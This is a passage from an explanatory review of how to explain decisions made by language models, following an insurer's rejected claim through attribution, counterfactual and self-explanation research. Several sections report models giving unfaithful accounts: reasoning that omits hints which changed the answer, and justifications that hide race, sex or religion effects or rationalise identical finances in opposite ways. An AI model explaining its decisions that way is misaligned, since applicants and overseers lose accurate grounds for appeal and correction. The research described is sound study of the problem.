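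Images and text also differ in whether a small change is sure to preserve meaning. A sufficiently small change to every pixel never alters what a picture shows, but changing one word can reverse what a text says, so no limit on the number of edited words can guarantee that the claimant's account stays the same. Neither pixel distance nor edit distance tracks meaning well, since moving the camera slightly changes most of the pixels in a photograph and a paraphrase changes most of the words in a statement.

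The surroundings of a gap also constrain its content much less in text than in a photograph. The words around a gap do not determine whether the other driver stopped, so any replacement adds some assertion about the accident. Deleting the whole sentence leaves good English, but the statement then omits the other driver, and a classifier trained on past claims may have learned to treat that omission as suspicious.

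*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models to edit a picture and a text so that together they change a classifier's decision, then restores each original separately to measure how much it contributed. The method edits the picture by adding and removing noise, as other diffusion methods do, but it edits the text by replacing whole lines or sentences with others from the training data, or by leaving their places empty. It flagged inputs with planted shortcuts almost perfectly (AUCs of 0.987 and 1.000), although the planted text shortcut was a separate line, which suits a method that replaces whole lines.

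Such a method would repaint a patch of the door in the insurer's claim, but it would replace the claimant's sentences with sentences from other people's claims. Each replacement would be natural English but might contradict the rest of the statement. The method also could not test a change to a single word unless a past claim contained the resulting sentence. To answer a specific question, such as whether the "not" in "had not stopped" led to the rejection, the insurer would do better to write the alternative itself, correct every other sentence that depends on it, and run the classifier on both versions.

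## What changes when a general language model makes the decision?

Suppose the insurer replaces its text classifier with a general language model to decide on the claimant's statement. Nobody trained this model on the insurer's past claims, so the insurer can no longer tell the claimant what kind of cases the model learned from. But the insurer now writes some of the grounds for the decision as plain-language instructions, and it can delete a rule from them and rerun the claim in seconds.

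The claimant sees almost none of the prompt the model receives. It might contain two pages of instructions, several policy clauses, records that a search program retrieved from the insurer's files, and the claimant's 200-word statement. If the search program retrieved another customer's record by mistake, that record could decide the claim, and an explanation based on testing only the statement would miss it. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that even changing a date in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's text, affects a model's results.

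### Choosing what to measure

A classifier returns a score, but a general language model may return a letter, so an engineer has to choose a number to track before probing the model. For the claim, the obvious choice is the probability of "reject" divided by the combined probability of "reject" and "approve", measured at the point where the model gives its verdict. Tracking the probability of the exact same letter instead would make the claimant's name look important even if it didn't affect the verdict, because the model is unlikely to write the name when it isn't in the input.

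When an interface returns no probabilities, as some don't, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model answer each altered prompt and scores how similar the new answer is to the original answer. Similarity can also mislead, since "we can pay" and "we cannot pay" have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings. A second language model could compare the answers by meaning, but in *MaxShapley* (2025) a language model judge gave two equivalent answers quality scores of 1.0 and 0.3.

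Vendors now also sell interfaces that return a probability directly. OpenAI's version, built with its GPT-6 Luna model, became generally available in October 2026 (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). When Willison (*Release*, 2026) asked it whether a photograph of pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0. An insurer that used such an interface would again have a score and a threshold.

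That score can depend heavily on how the insurer asks the question. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such systems on questions with known probabilities, such as the chance of drawing a red token from a bag whose contents the prompt lists. The study compared each answer with several thresholds and counted a decision as wrong if the exact probability fell on the other side of the threshold. GPT-6 Luna's decisions were wrong 0.1% of the time with yes/no questions, but 16.5% of the time with multiple-choice questions about the same events. A rule that ignored the text was wrong less often (13.9%) than the multiple-choice decisions. According to *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026), people often keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

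### A boundary that becomes a band

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose the model approves this claim with probability 0.6, and the claimant happened to get a rejection. The probability that two identical requests agree is

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

which is hardly better than two coin tosses.

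The claimant's unchanged statement therefore has a 60% chance of being a valid counterfactual to itself. The decision boundary has become a band of statements that the model sometimes approves and sometimes rejects, between those it almost always approves and those it almost always rejects, so a useful explanation has to give probabilities. For example, the insurer might say that adding a repair invoice would raise the chance of approval from 60% to 95%.

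An engineer who estimates such probabilities by counting outcomes would need about 1,500 runs of each version to detect a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Reading the probability from the interface takes one run, unless the model writes out its reasoning first. The probability of "reject" then depends on what the model wrote, so the engineer has to average over many runs again.

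The insurer can remove most of this randomness with a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so this claim should always pass. In practice, identical requests can still get different answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that vendors process many customers' requests together and that the grouping can slightly change the arithmetic. The decision on a claim close to 50% could therefore depend on who else was using the service at that moment.

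How much a language model's answers vary when a question is repeated depends on the task. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) repeated data-processing questions 50 times and got equivalent answers more than 99% of the time. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations to rate responsibility and similar matters in healthcare cases, ten times each. A model's most common answer came up in a median of 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. Deciding whether a statement sounds honest is probably closer to those ratings than to data processing.

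### Rewording the instructions

Repeating a request doesn't show whether the decision depends on how the request is worded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), two similar prompts for selecting genes each gave highly stable results when repeated, but the two sets of results differed. The prompts also differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain part of the difference.

Small models can be very sensitive to the wording and format of a prompt. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models that decide whether to flag a text under a written policy. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of acceptable texts. The figure fell to 49% when the researchers reworded the policy and to 33% when they swapped the letters that stood for the two answers. Qwen2.5-7B, also a small model, changed much less on the same benchmark (21%, 24% and 16%).

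Other recent evidence is more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 questions about which of two subjects to attend to first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. Paraphrasing the questions caused no statistically reliable shift in the answers, although the researchers used only paraphrases that had passed strict checks. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), six models' judgments about online discussions stayed broadly consistent across five versions of the instructions. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarises earlier research that found larger models generally more robust, though some paraphrases still reversed a yes/no answer.

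Larger and newer models are not always robust to changes in the form of a question, however. Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Luna about each of the four colours in a bag separately. The four probabilities should add up to 1, and with yes/no questions they did. When the model instead had to choose between "The drawn token is red" and "The drawn token is a colour other than red", and so on for each colour, the total differed from 1 by 1.76 on average.

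An insurer could measure how the wording of its instructions affected the rejected claim by running the claim again under twenty careful paraphrases of them. If eight paraphrases led to approval, the rejection would be partly due to the phrasing an employee happened to choose.

### Removing sentences and documents

In a long prompt, it is practical to remove whole sentences. Unlike deleting words, this usually leaves fluent text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extended LIME's approach to find which parts of a prompt led a model to write a given statement. On the claim, this method would work as follows.

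1. Keep the request for a decision fixed and split the rest of the prompt into sentences. Suppose there are 98.
2. Make 32 copies of the prompt, and in each copy keep or delete every sentence at random with equal probability.
3. For each copy, compute the probability p of the original answer, here "reject". The model doesn't have to write anything new.
4. Convert each probability to g = log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
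5. Find the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (gᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if copy i contains sentence j and 0 if it doesn't. The last term penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

The remaining weights are the explanation. Suppose a sentence in a retrieved record gets a weight of 1.5. The full prompt gives "reject" a probability of 0.4, so g is about −0.41. Without the sentence, the formula predicts −1.91, a probability of 0.13. The engineer should check this prediction by deleting only that sentence and running the model again, because the formula was fitted to prompts missing about half their sentences.

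Thirty-two copies can be enough for 98 sentences because an answer usually depends on only a few of them. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summaries with two small models. With 32 runs, it matched or beat the alternatives, which included deleting one sentence at a time. When an attacker had planted an instruction in the prompt, the method ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. Explaining an answer this way takes about 32 times as much computation as producing it.

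A fact that appears twice in the prompt can mislead the method, just as the two patches of rust on the door can, because its effect doesn't fit a linear formula. Sentences can also depend on each other. If the statement reads "The other driver stopped. My brother got out. He was shouting," deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to the other driver.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) captures sentences that act together by fitting decision trees to the results instead of a linear formula. This reproduced the models' outputs about 15–25% more faithfully, but for 98 sentences it would take roughly 1,300 to 5,200 runs at the tested settings. Working with whole documents takes fewer runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimates Shapley values with about ten runs per retrieved document, so twelve documents would take 120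 runs instead of the 4,096 needed for every combination. The estimate assumes that the documents are independent, which the researchers call unrealistic because documents retrieved for one query often overlap.

Other methods need fewer model runs because they use the model's internals. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each earlier token. The method deletes random passages from a set of training examples to learn which attention weights predict the effect of a deletion. Explaining a new answer then requires no deletions, and the results were about as reliable as those of methods that repeat the deletions for every answer.

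Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of deleting each token with a proven limit on the error. To reach an error of about ε, they need a number of runs proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This formula doesn't include the length of the prompt, although each run takes longer on a longer prompt. The guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly enough as the method gradually fades tokens out. The experiments used a model with only one billion parameters.

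None of these methods can remove what the model already knows. Suppose the insurer's prompt includes a well-known rule of insurance law. Deleting it may have no effect, because the model learned the rule in training, but the rule could still have decided the claim. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this with cybersecurity questions and six passages of background for each. They ran four attribution methods on a model, then trained the model on the source of three of the passages and ran the methods again. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B:

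| Method | Benefit of the passages kept by the top three alone | Benefit lost without the top three | Agreement of rankings before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 78% | 19% | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 84% | 24% | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 78% | 24% | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 100% | 44% | 0.37 |

Agreement of 1 would mean identical rankings. TracLLM was best at finding passages that helped the model answer correctly, but its ranking changed most after training. No method did much better than chance at identifying whether a passage's information came from the prompt or from training.

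### Reaching the model through a vendor

An insurer that rents a model can't see its attention weights or gradients, and may not get full probabilities either. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) ran its own method through commercial interfaces but had to run ContextCite on a local machine. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes the closed model's answer and uses a smaller open model to compute which words made it likely. This needs far fewer paid requests, but it measures the smaller model's probabilities, so the claimant would get an explanation of a model that didn't decide the claim.

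Vendors also control settings that the insurer may not know. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports that none of the interfaces it used disclosed the default settings for picking tokens. The model can also change. Zhou and colleagues asked nine systems the same questions again after about 11 days, under unchanged model names, and between 0.2% and 6.5% of the threshold decisions changed. For the least stable system, yes/no questions were more accurate than multiple-choice questions in the first run but less accurate in one of two later runs.

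An announced update can change more. Between two versions of another system, the average error on multiple-choice questions about the bags fell from 0.210 to 0.037. An explanation made with the new version may therefore not apply to a claim that the old one rejected. The training experiment by Trinh and colleagues suggests that the list of influential sentences might change even if the decision stays the same, though they trained the model on the relevant material, which an ordinary update may not do.

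Some interfaces let the insurer request a fixed version of a model, but vendors eventually withdraw old versions. OpenAI's list of model names marks some as deprecated, with a shutdown date of 10 August 2026. If one of those models produced a rejection in July and the claimant appealed in September, the insurer could no longer rerun the model. It would need to have saved the full prompt, the settings and the probability of each verdict, and to have run any probes before the shutdown. An insurer that hosts an open model itself can keep a copy for as long as appeals are possible.

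### Several models and a human reviewer

The insurer might use one model call to extract facts from the statement, another to select policy clauses and a third to decide. If each call gives an equivalent result on 95% of reruns, and the variations are independent, all three will do so on only about 86% of reruns. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation matters only if it changes something relevant to the process, so a different phrasing of the same extracted facts would be harmless if the later steps treated it the same way.

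Editing the statement can also change which clauses and records reach the final call. If the engineer adds "it was raining" and reruns everything, the search may retrieve a clause on weather damage. The same edit might have no effect if the engineer keeps the retrieved documents fixed. The full rerun shows what would have happened if the claimant had written that sentence, while the test with fixed documents shows only how the sentence affects the final call. An explanation should specify which test the insurer ran.

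Attributing only the final verdict can miss its real source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the model's own previous sentence, so deleting the birth year from the prompt may barely affect it. Similarly, once a model has written "The dates do not match", the word "reject" may depend more on that sentence than on anything in the file. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how the steps of a model's written reasoning influence one another, using a number of runs proportional to the number of steps. Tracing influence back through a long series of calls takes more computation. In the conversations that *Tokengeist* (2026) examines, each application of ContextCite requires 64 runs over the conversation.

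The insurer can't probe a human reviewer in the same way, because the reviewer will remember the file. It could show altered versions to other reviewers, but that would reveal how its staff tend to decide, not why this reviewer upheld the rejection. If the reviewer saw the model's recommendation first, even a perfect attribution would explain only the recommendation. The insurer could learn more by having the reviewer record a decision and a reason before seeing the recommendation.

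## Can a language model explain its own decision?

If a general language model rejected the claim, the insurer could ask the model for its reasons instead of probing it. A model's account of why it gave an answer is called a self-explanation. Self-explanations take almost no effort to get, and the claimant could ask follow-up questions. They contain some information about how a model decides, but they often leave out influences that experiments can detect. Models are also poor at finding the smallest change that would have reversed their own decision.

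Chain-of-thought reasoning is text that a model writes before giving its decision. It can contribute to the decision and still be incomplete. For example, the model might write four paragraphs about the dates in a claim but lean towards rejecting it because of something the text never mentions.

If the insurer asks the model for reasons after the verdict, the explanation it writes cannot have contributed to that verdict. The model only has to write something that fits the claim and the verdict, and it could do that just as well for a verdict someone else had reached.

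A self-generated counterfactual is one the model writes about its own decision, such as "I would have approved this claim with a repair invoice". It is the easiest form to check, because the insurer can add an invoice and run the claim again in a new conversation, where the earlier verdict cannot influence the model.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their hints included a pattern in the position of the answers and an authority figure's endorsement of one answer. The hints shifted the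 models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

Those models were prompted to write out their reasoning. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still leave out something that changed the answer.

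Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

The reasoning acknowledged some types of influential hint much more often than others. It acknowledged 79.4% of those presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, and only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer in an earlier conversation. Influences in an insurance file, such as an assessor's note or a record that the model had rejected the same claim before, are probably more like the last two types than the first.

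These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When the hint was the professor's opinion, a procedure that began with a keyword search gave 97.3%, because it accepted any mention of the professor. The figure fell to 53.9% when a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the opinion. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its influenced answers in this study, almost twice its rate in the earlier one. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

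The claimant might see only the final answer, not the reasoning. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword searches are crude, and the answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. But an insurer that copies only the final answer into its letter could easily leave out an influence that appears in its own records.

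In a different test, which Young also describes, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

### Race and sex in hiring and lending

Planted hints are artificial, so later studies looked for unmentioned influences in more realistic decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names and other details that signal race and sex. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination. With short prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top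 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

Three models had a measurable bias, but keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in their written justifications. The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interview 10–11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or sex for 63 résumés, and none of the reasoning acknowledged either.

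Some of those 63 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case the written reasoning left nothing out. But random changes would favour each group about equally often, so they are unlikely to account for a gap of 10 points. There is also evidence from inside four other models, all open, where the gaps fell below 2.5 points when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the internal activity associated with race and sex. They suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on difficult tasks, where a model needs it to reach an answer. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can decide without the reasoning and still write a plausible justification.

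Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences on a model's decisions that its reasoning doesn't mention. A language model looks at 30 applications and suggests features that might matter. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes it, and the model under test decides on both. The method reports a feature if the decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain and the reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

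The study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, usually without citing gender or race as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For two applications with identical finances, its reasoning described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to an applicant who saw only that one.

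Not all of these influences concern protected groups. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone. If the insurer's model behaved like this, a claimant who wrote casually would be at a disadvantage, and the explanation would not reveal this.

The direction of such biases is also hard to guess. Every unmentioned race or sex bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women or minority groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports the same pattern for race and sex in 29 models, but it also reports a penalty for disabled candidates.

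Mentioning race in a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily explain how race affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, however, Grok's reasoning often mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so a feature could influence Grok's decisions but be missing from their list of unmentioned biases because the reasoning called it irrelevant.

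Their method can also miss an influence that no model suggests, and some rewritten applications may differ from the originals in more than the intended feature. In one test, it found 85% of the biases that the researchers had planted and told the model to hide. The insurer could run a simpler version of the method on a single claim by changing the claimant's name, then running the original and the altered claim many times each.

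### Asking for the smallest change

Self-generated counterfactuals avoid some of these problems because anyone who can run the model can test them. Checking whether a smaller change would also alter the decision is still impractical for ordinary text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids this difficulty by using tables small enough to test completely.

The researchers built three tasks. In the income task, a model receives a person's age, from 17 to 96, and one of 24 levels of education, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. There are 80 × 24 = 1,920 possible combinations. The other two tasks, predicting house prices and heart disease, have 1,600 and 1,936 cases respectively, each with four features.

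1. Turn every row of the table into a short description and have the model classify it. The complete set of answers shows exactly where the model's decision boundary lies.
2. After each answer, have the model revise the description so that it would have given the other answer.
3. Run the revised description in a new conversation. The counterfactual is valid if the answer changes.
4. Compare the size of the revision with the smallest one that would have worked, which step 1 has already revealed.

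To measure the size of a change, the researchers use Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results:

d(z, z′) = (1/K) × Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here K is the number of features. Adding eight years to someone's age and leaving their education unchanged gives a distance of (8/79 + 0) / 2, or about 0.05. The excess distance is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest valid one. An excess of 0 means no smaller change would have worked.

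The test covered seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, most of their answers were valid but changed far more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease, where 1 is the full span of the table. To turn a house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the table (four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time, which is correct but doesn't show where the boundary is.

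When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. Average validity on the income task fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The counterfactuals that did reverse the decision were much closer to the boundary, with an average excess of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. But the models found an exact minimum in only 14.9% of cases on average, and no model did so in more than 32% on any task. The table shows these results alongside a separate test of whether each model could identify which of four cases was nearest to a given one.

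| Model | Exact minimum: income | Exact minimum: house prices | Exact minimum: heart disease | Chose the nearest of four cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 70.7% |
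| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% | 72.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% | 100.0% |

An inability to measure distance can't be the main explanation, because both DeepSeek models compared distances almost perfectly but did worst on income. Gemma did best on income despite being the weakest at comparing distances.

An unstable boundary doesn't explain the failures either. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times and reran Llama 3.3 70B with some randomness. Its answers changed only in a narrow region around the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. The trade-off between validity and minimality also persisted with three other measures of distance and with 20 rewordings of each request for a counterfactual.

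The remaining possible cause is poor self-prediction. To find the smallest change that would alter its answer, a model has to predict how it would classify a case it has not yet seen. In 30 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do this. Instead, the model often referred to the decision boundary of some external model. When they gave it a six-step plan that required self-prediction, validity on house prices rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the predictions were often wrong. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation.

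Either kind of failure harms the claimant. The model's answer might be that the claim would have passed with a police report, two witnesses and a film of the accident, when an invoice would have been enough. Or its answer might be that an invoice would have been enough, and the claimant would pay for one and be rejected again.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer study of texts rather than tables, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that each doubling of a model's size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the share of counterfactuals that reversed its own prediction. The larger models' rewrites stayed close to the original in meaning, and their edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked as reasons. This suggests that validity improves with size, but it doesn't settle whether larger models can find the boundary,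 because nobody knows the smallest possible edit for those texts.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

An explanation can be useful without locating the boundary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. In the paper's test, a second language model receives a case, the first model's answer, and a similar case that differs in one or two features. It then predicts the first model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.

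The measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so

NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

An NSG of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct. A negative value means that they made the predictions worse.

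Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the pairs came from real records in areas such as health, employment and income. Averaged over five predictors, the results showed that explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The smallest models did worst, but larger commercial models did not do consistently better than smaller ones. Using the reasoning text instead of the explanation meant for users led to the same conclusion.

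The NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions of their answers less accurate. In one case, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

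Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. About 15% of the smallest model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with 6–9% for the large commercial models. A claimant would have no way to recognise such an explanation.

Part of the measured gain may have little to do with what the explanations say. Without an explanation, the predictors wrongly expected the answer to change in 17–39% of the cases where it stayed the same, depending on the predictor. With an explanation, the rate fell to 12–20%. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the explanations correcting a bias in the predictors. But an explanation could have some of the same effect just by making the original answer seem better grounded. The two most accurate predictors, which needed less correction, gained about 5 percentage points, compared with 11–12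 for the other three.

To test whether it matters which model writes the explanation, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. In the GPT-5 family, for example, self-explanations scored 35.9% and those from other families 31.7%. So another model, given only the case and the verdict, could have supplied most of the useful information in a self-explanation.

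### How both results can hold

Suppose the insurer's model approves claims up to £3,000, and it rejects one for £5,000, explaining that the amount is high. The explanation helps an observer predict that a similar claim for £1,000 would pass. But if asked for the smallest reduction that would work, the model might suggest lowering the claim to £4,500, which would still fail. If asked for any reduction that would work, it might suggest £100, which would pass but is far below the limit. Knowing which features matter, and in which direction, is enough to improve predictions but not to find the point where the decision changes.

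The tests also have different standards of success. An NSG of 0.30 is a good result on average, but it still leaves 70% as many wrong predictions as before, which gives a single claimant little protection. A counterfactual has to be right for the particular case.

For a similar reason, a useful explanation can fail to mention a bias. If an applicant's sex changes 3% of a model's decisions, leaving it out of the explanation lowers a predictor's accuracy by at most about 3 points, and the explanation could still be very informative about the effects of income and debts. A high average NSG is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

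Some of the contrast may come from the two studies testing different models and using different versions of the income and heart disease tasks they shared. The prediction test took its cases from existing data and used broad categories, such as an age between 40 and 50. In the counterfactual test, the model had to find the case itself and give exact values.

### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

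The small advantage of self-explanations over outside ones suggests that models have some access to their own workings that an outsider lacks. Mayne and colleagues favour this interpretation. Reasoning that the outsider never saw could explain the advantage in reasoning models, but not in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such access in *Would this change your answer?* and found no evidence of it. They first collected odd behaviour from ordinary use and had a language model investigate the causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks a random number, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The program named its inputs "max" and "min". After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

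The researchers then trained models on thousands of such results, using yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the model's own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on a source of prompts they had not trained on. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that saw the same conversation. In a further test, two small models each learned to predict itself and the other from the same kind of data. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

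This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because small models trained on yes-or-no questions may lack an ability that larger models have when they write freely. Training models to write better explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone who can run a model can test an edit directly instead of asking the model about it. Each of their investigations cost $1–2 with Claude Opus, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. For a rejected claim, the insurer could treat the model's self-explanation as a list of edits to test. If the explanation cites a missing invoice, the insurer can add one, rerun the claim several times, and report the result in the letter.

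### What human readers gain

Most of these tests use language models as the readers, and the models may be poor substitutes for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model can make its prediction without using the explanation, so its success may not reflect what the explanation contains.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to related questions. One pair of questions asked whether a cheetah could outrun a car and whether it could outrun a sports car. The participants then predicted again with GPT-4's explanations also shown.

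Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Both might have risen a little because people were considering the question a second time. But a large increase in confidence with almost no increase in accuracy is worrying when someone is deciding whether to appeal.

The participants' notes help explain the result. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, people had to guess. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that didn't affect GPT-4's next answer.

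The explanations helped language models in the same study far more than they helped people. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two random guesses. The gains Mayne and colleagues report may therefore overstate what a claimant would learn. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and explanations from newer models might help people more.

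Explanations were about equally useful whether they came before or after the answer. For the language-model readers, reasons given afterwards were more useful than step-by-step reasoning by about one percentage point. An insurer that asks for reasons after the decision may not lose much usefulness, but the written reasoning can't have shaped that decision.

### Unequal explanations

Two people with the same case and the same decision might also receive explanations of different quality. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Five models received two versions of each scenario, identical except for the person's name or another sign of sex, race, age or religion. The prompt stated the decision, so the models were justifying a decision they had not made.

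The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 29.9 words on average. The difference was 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other.

Veldanda reports highly significant disparities on all eight measures, which include length, tone and reading level, but the statistical test is weak. It only checks whether the size of the difference, ignoring its direction, is greater than zero. Almost any two different texts differ in length, so explanations for two men called John and James would probably also show a significant disparity. The study doesn't compare names from the same group, which would show how much variation is normal.

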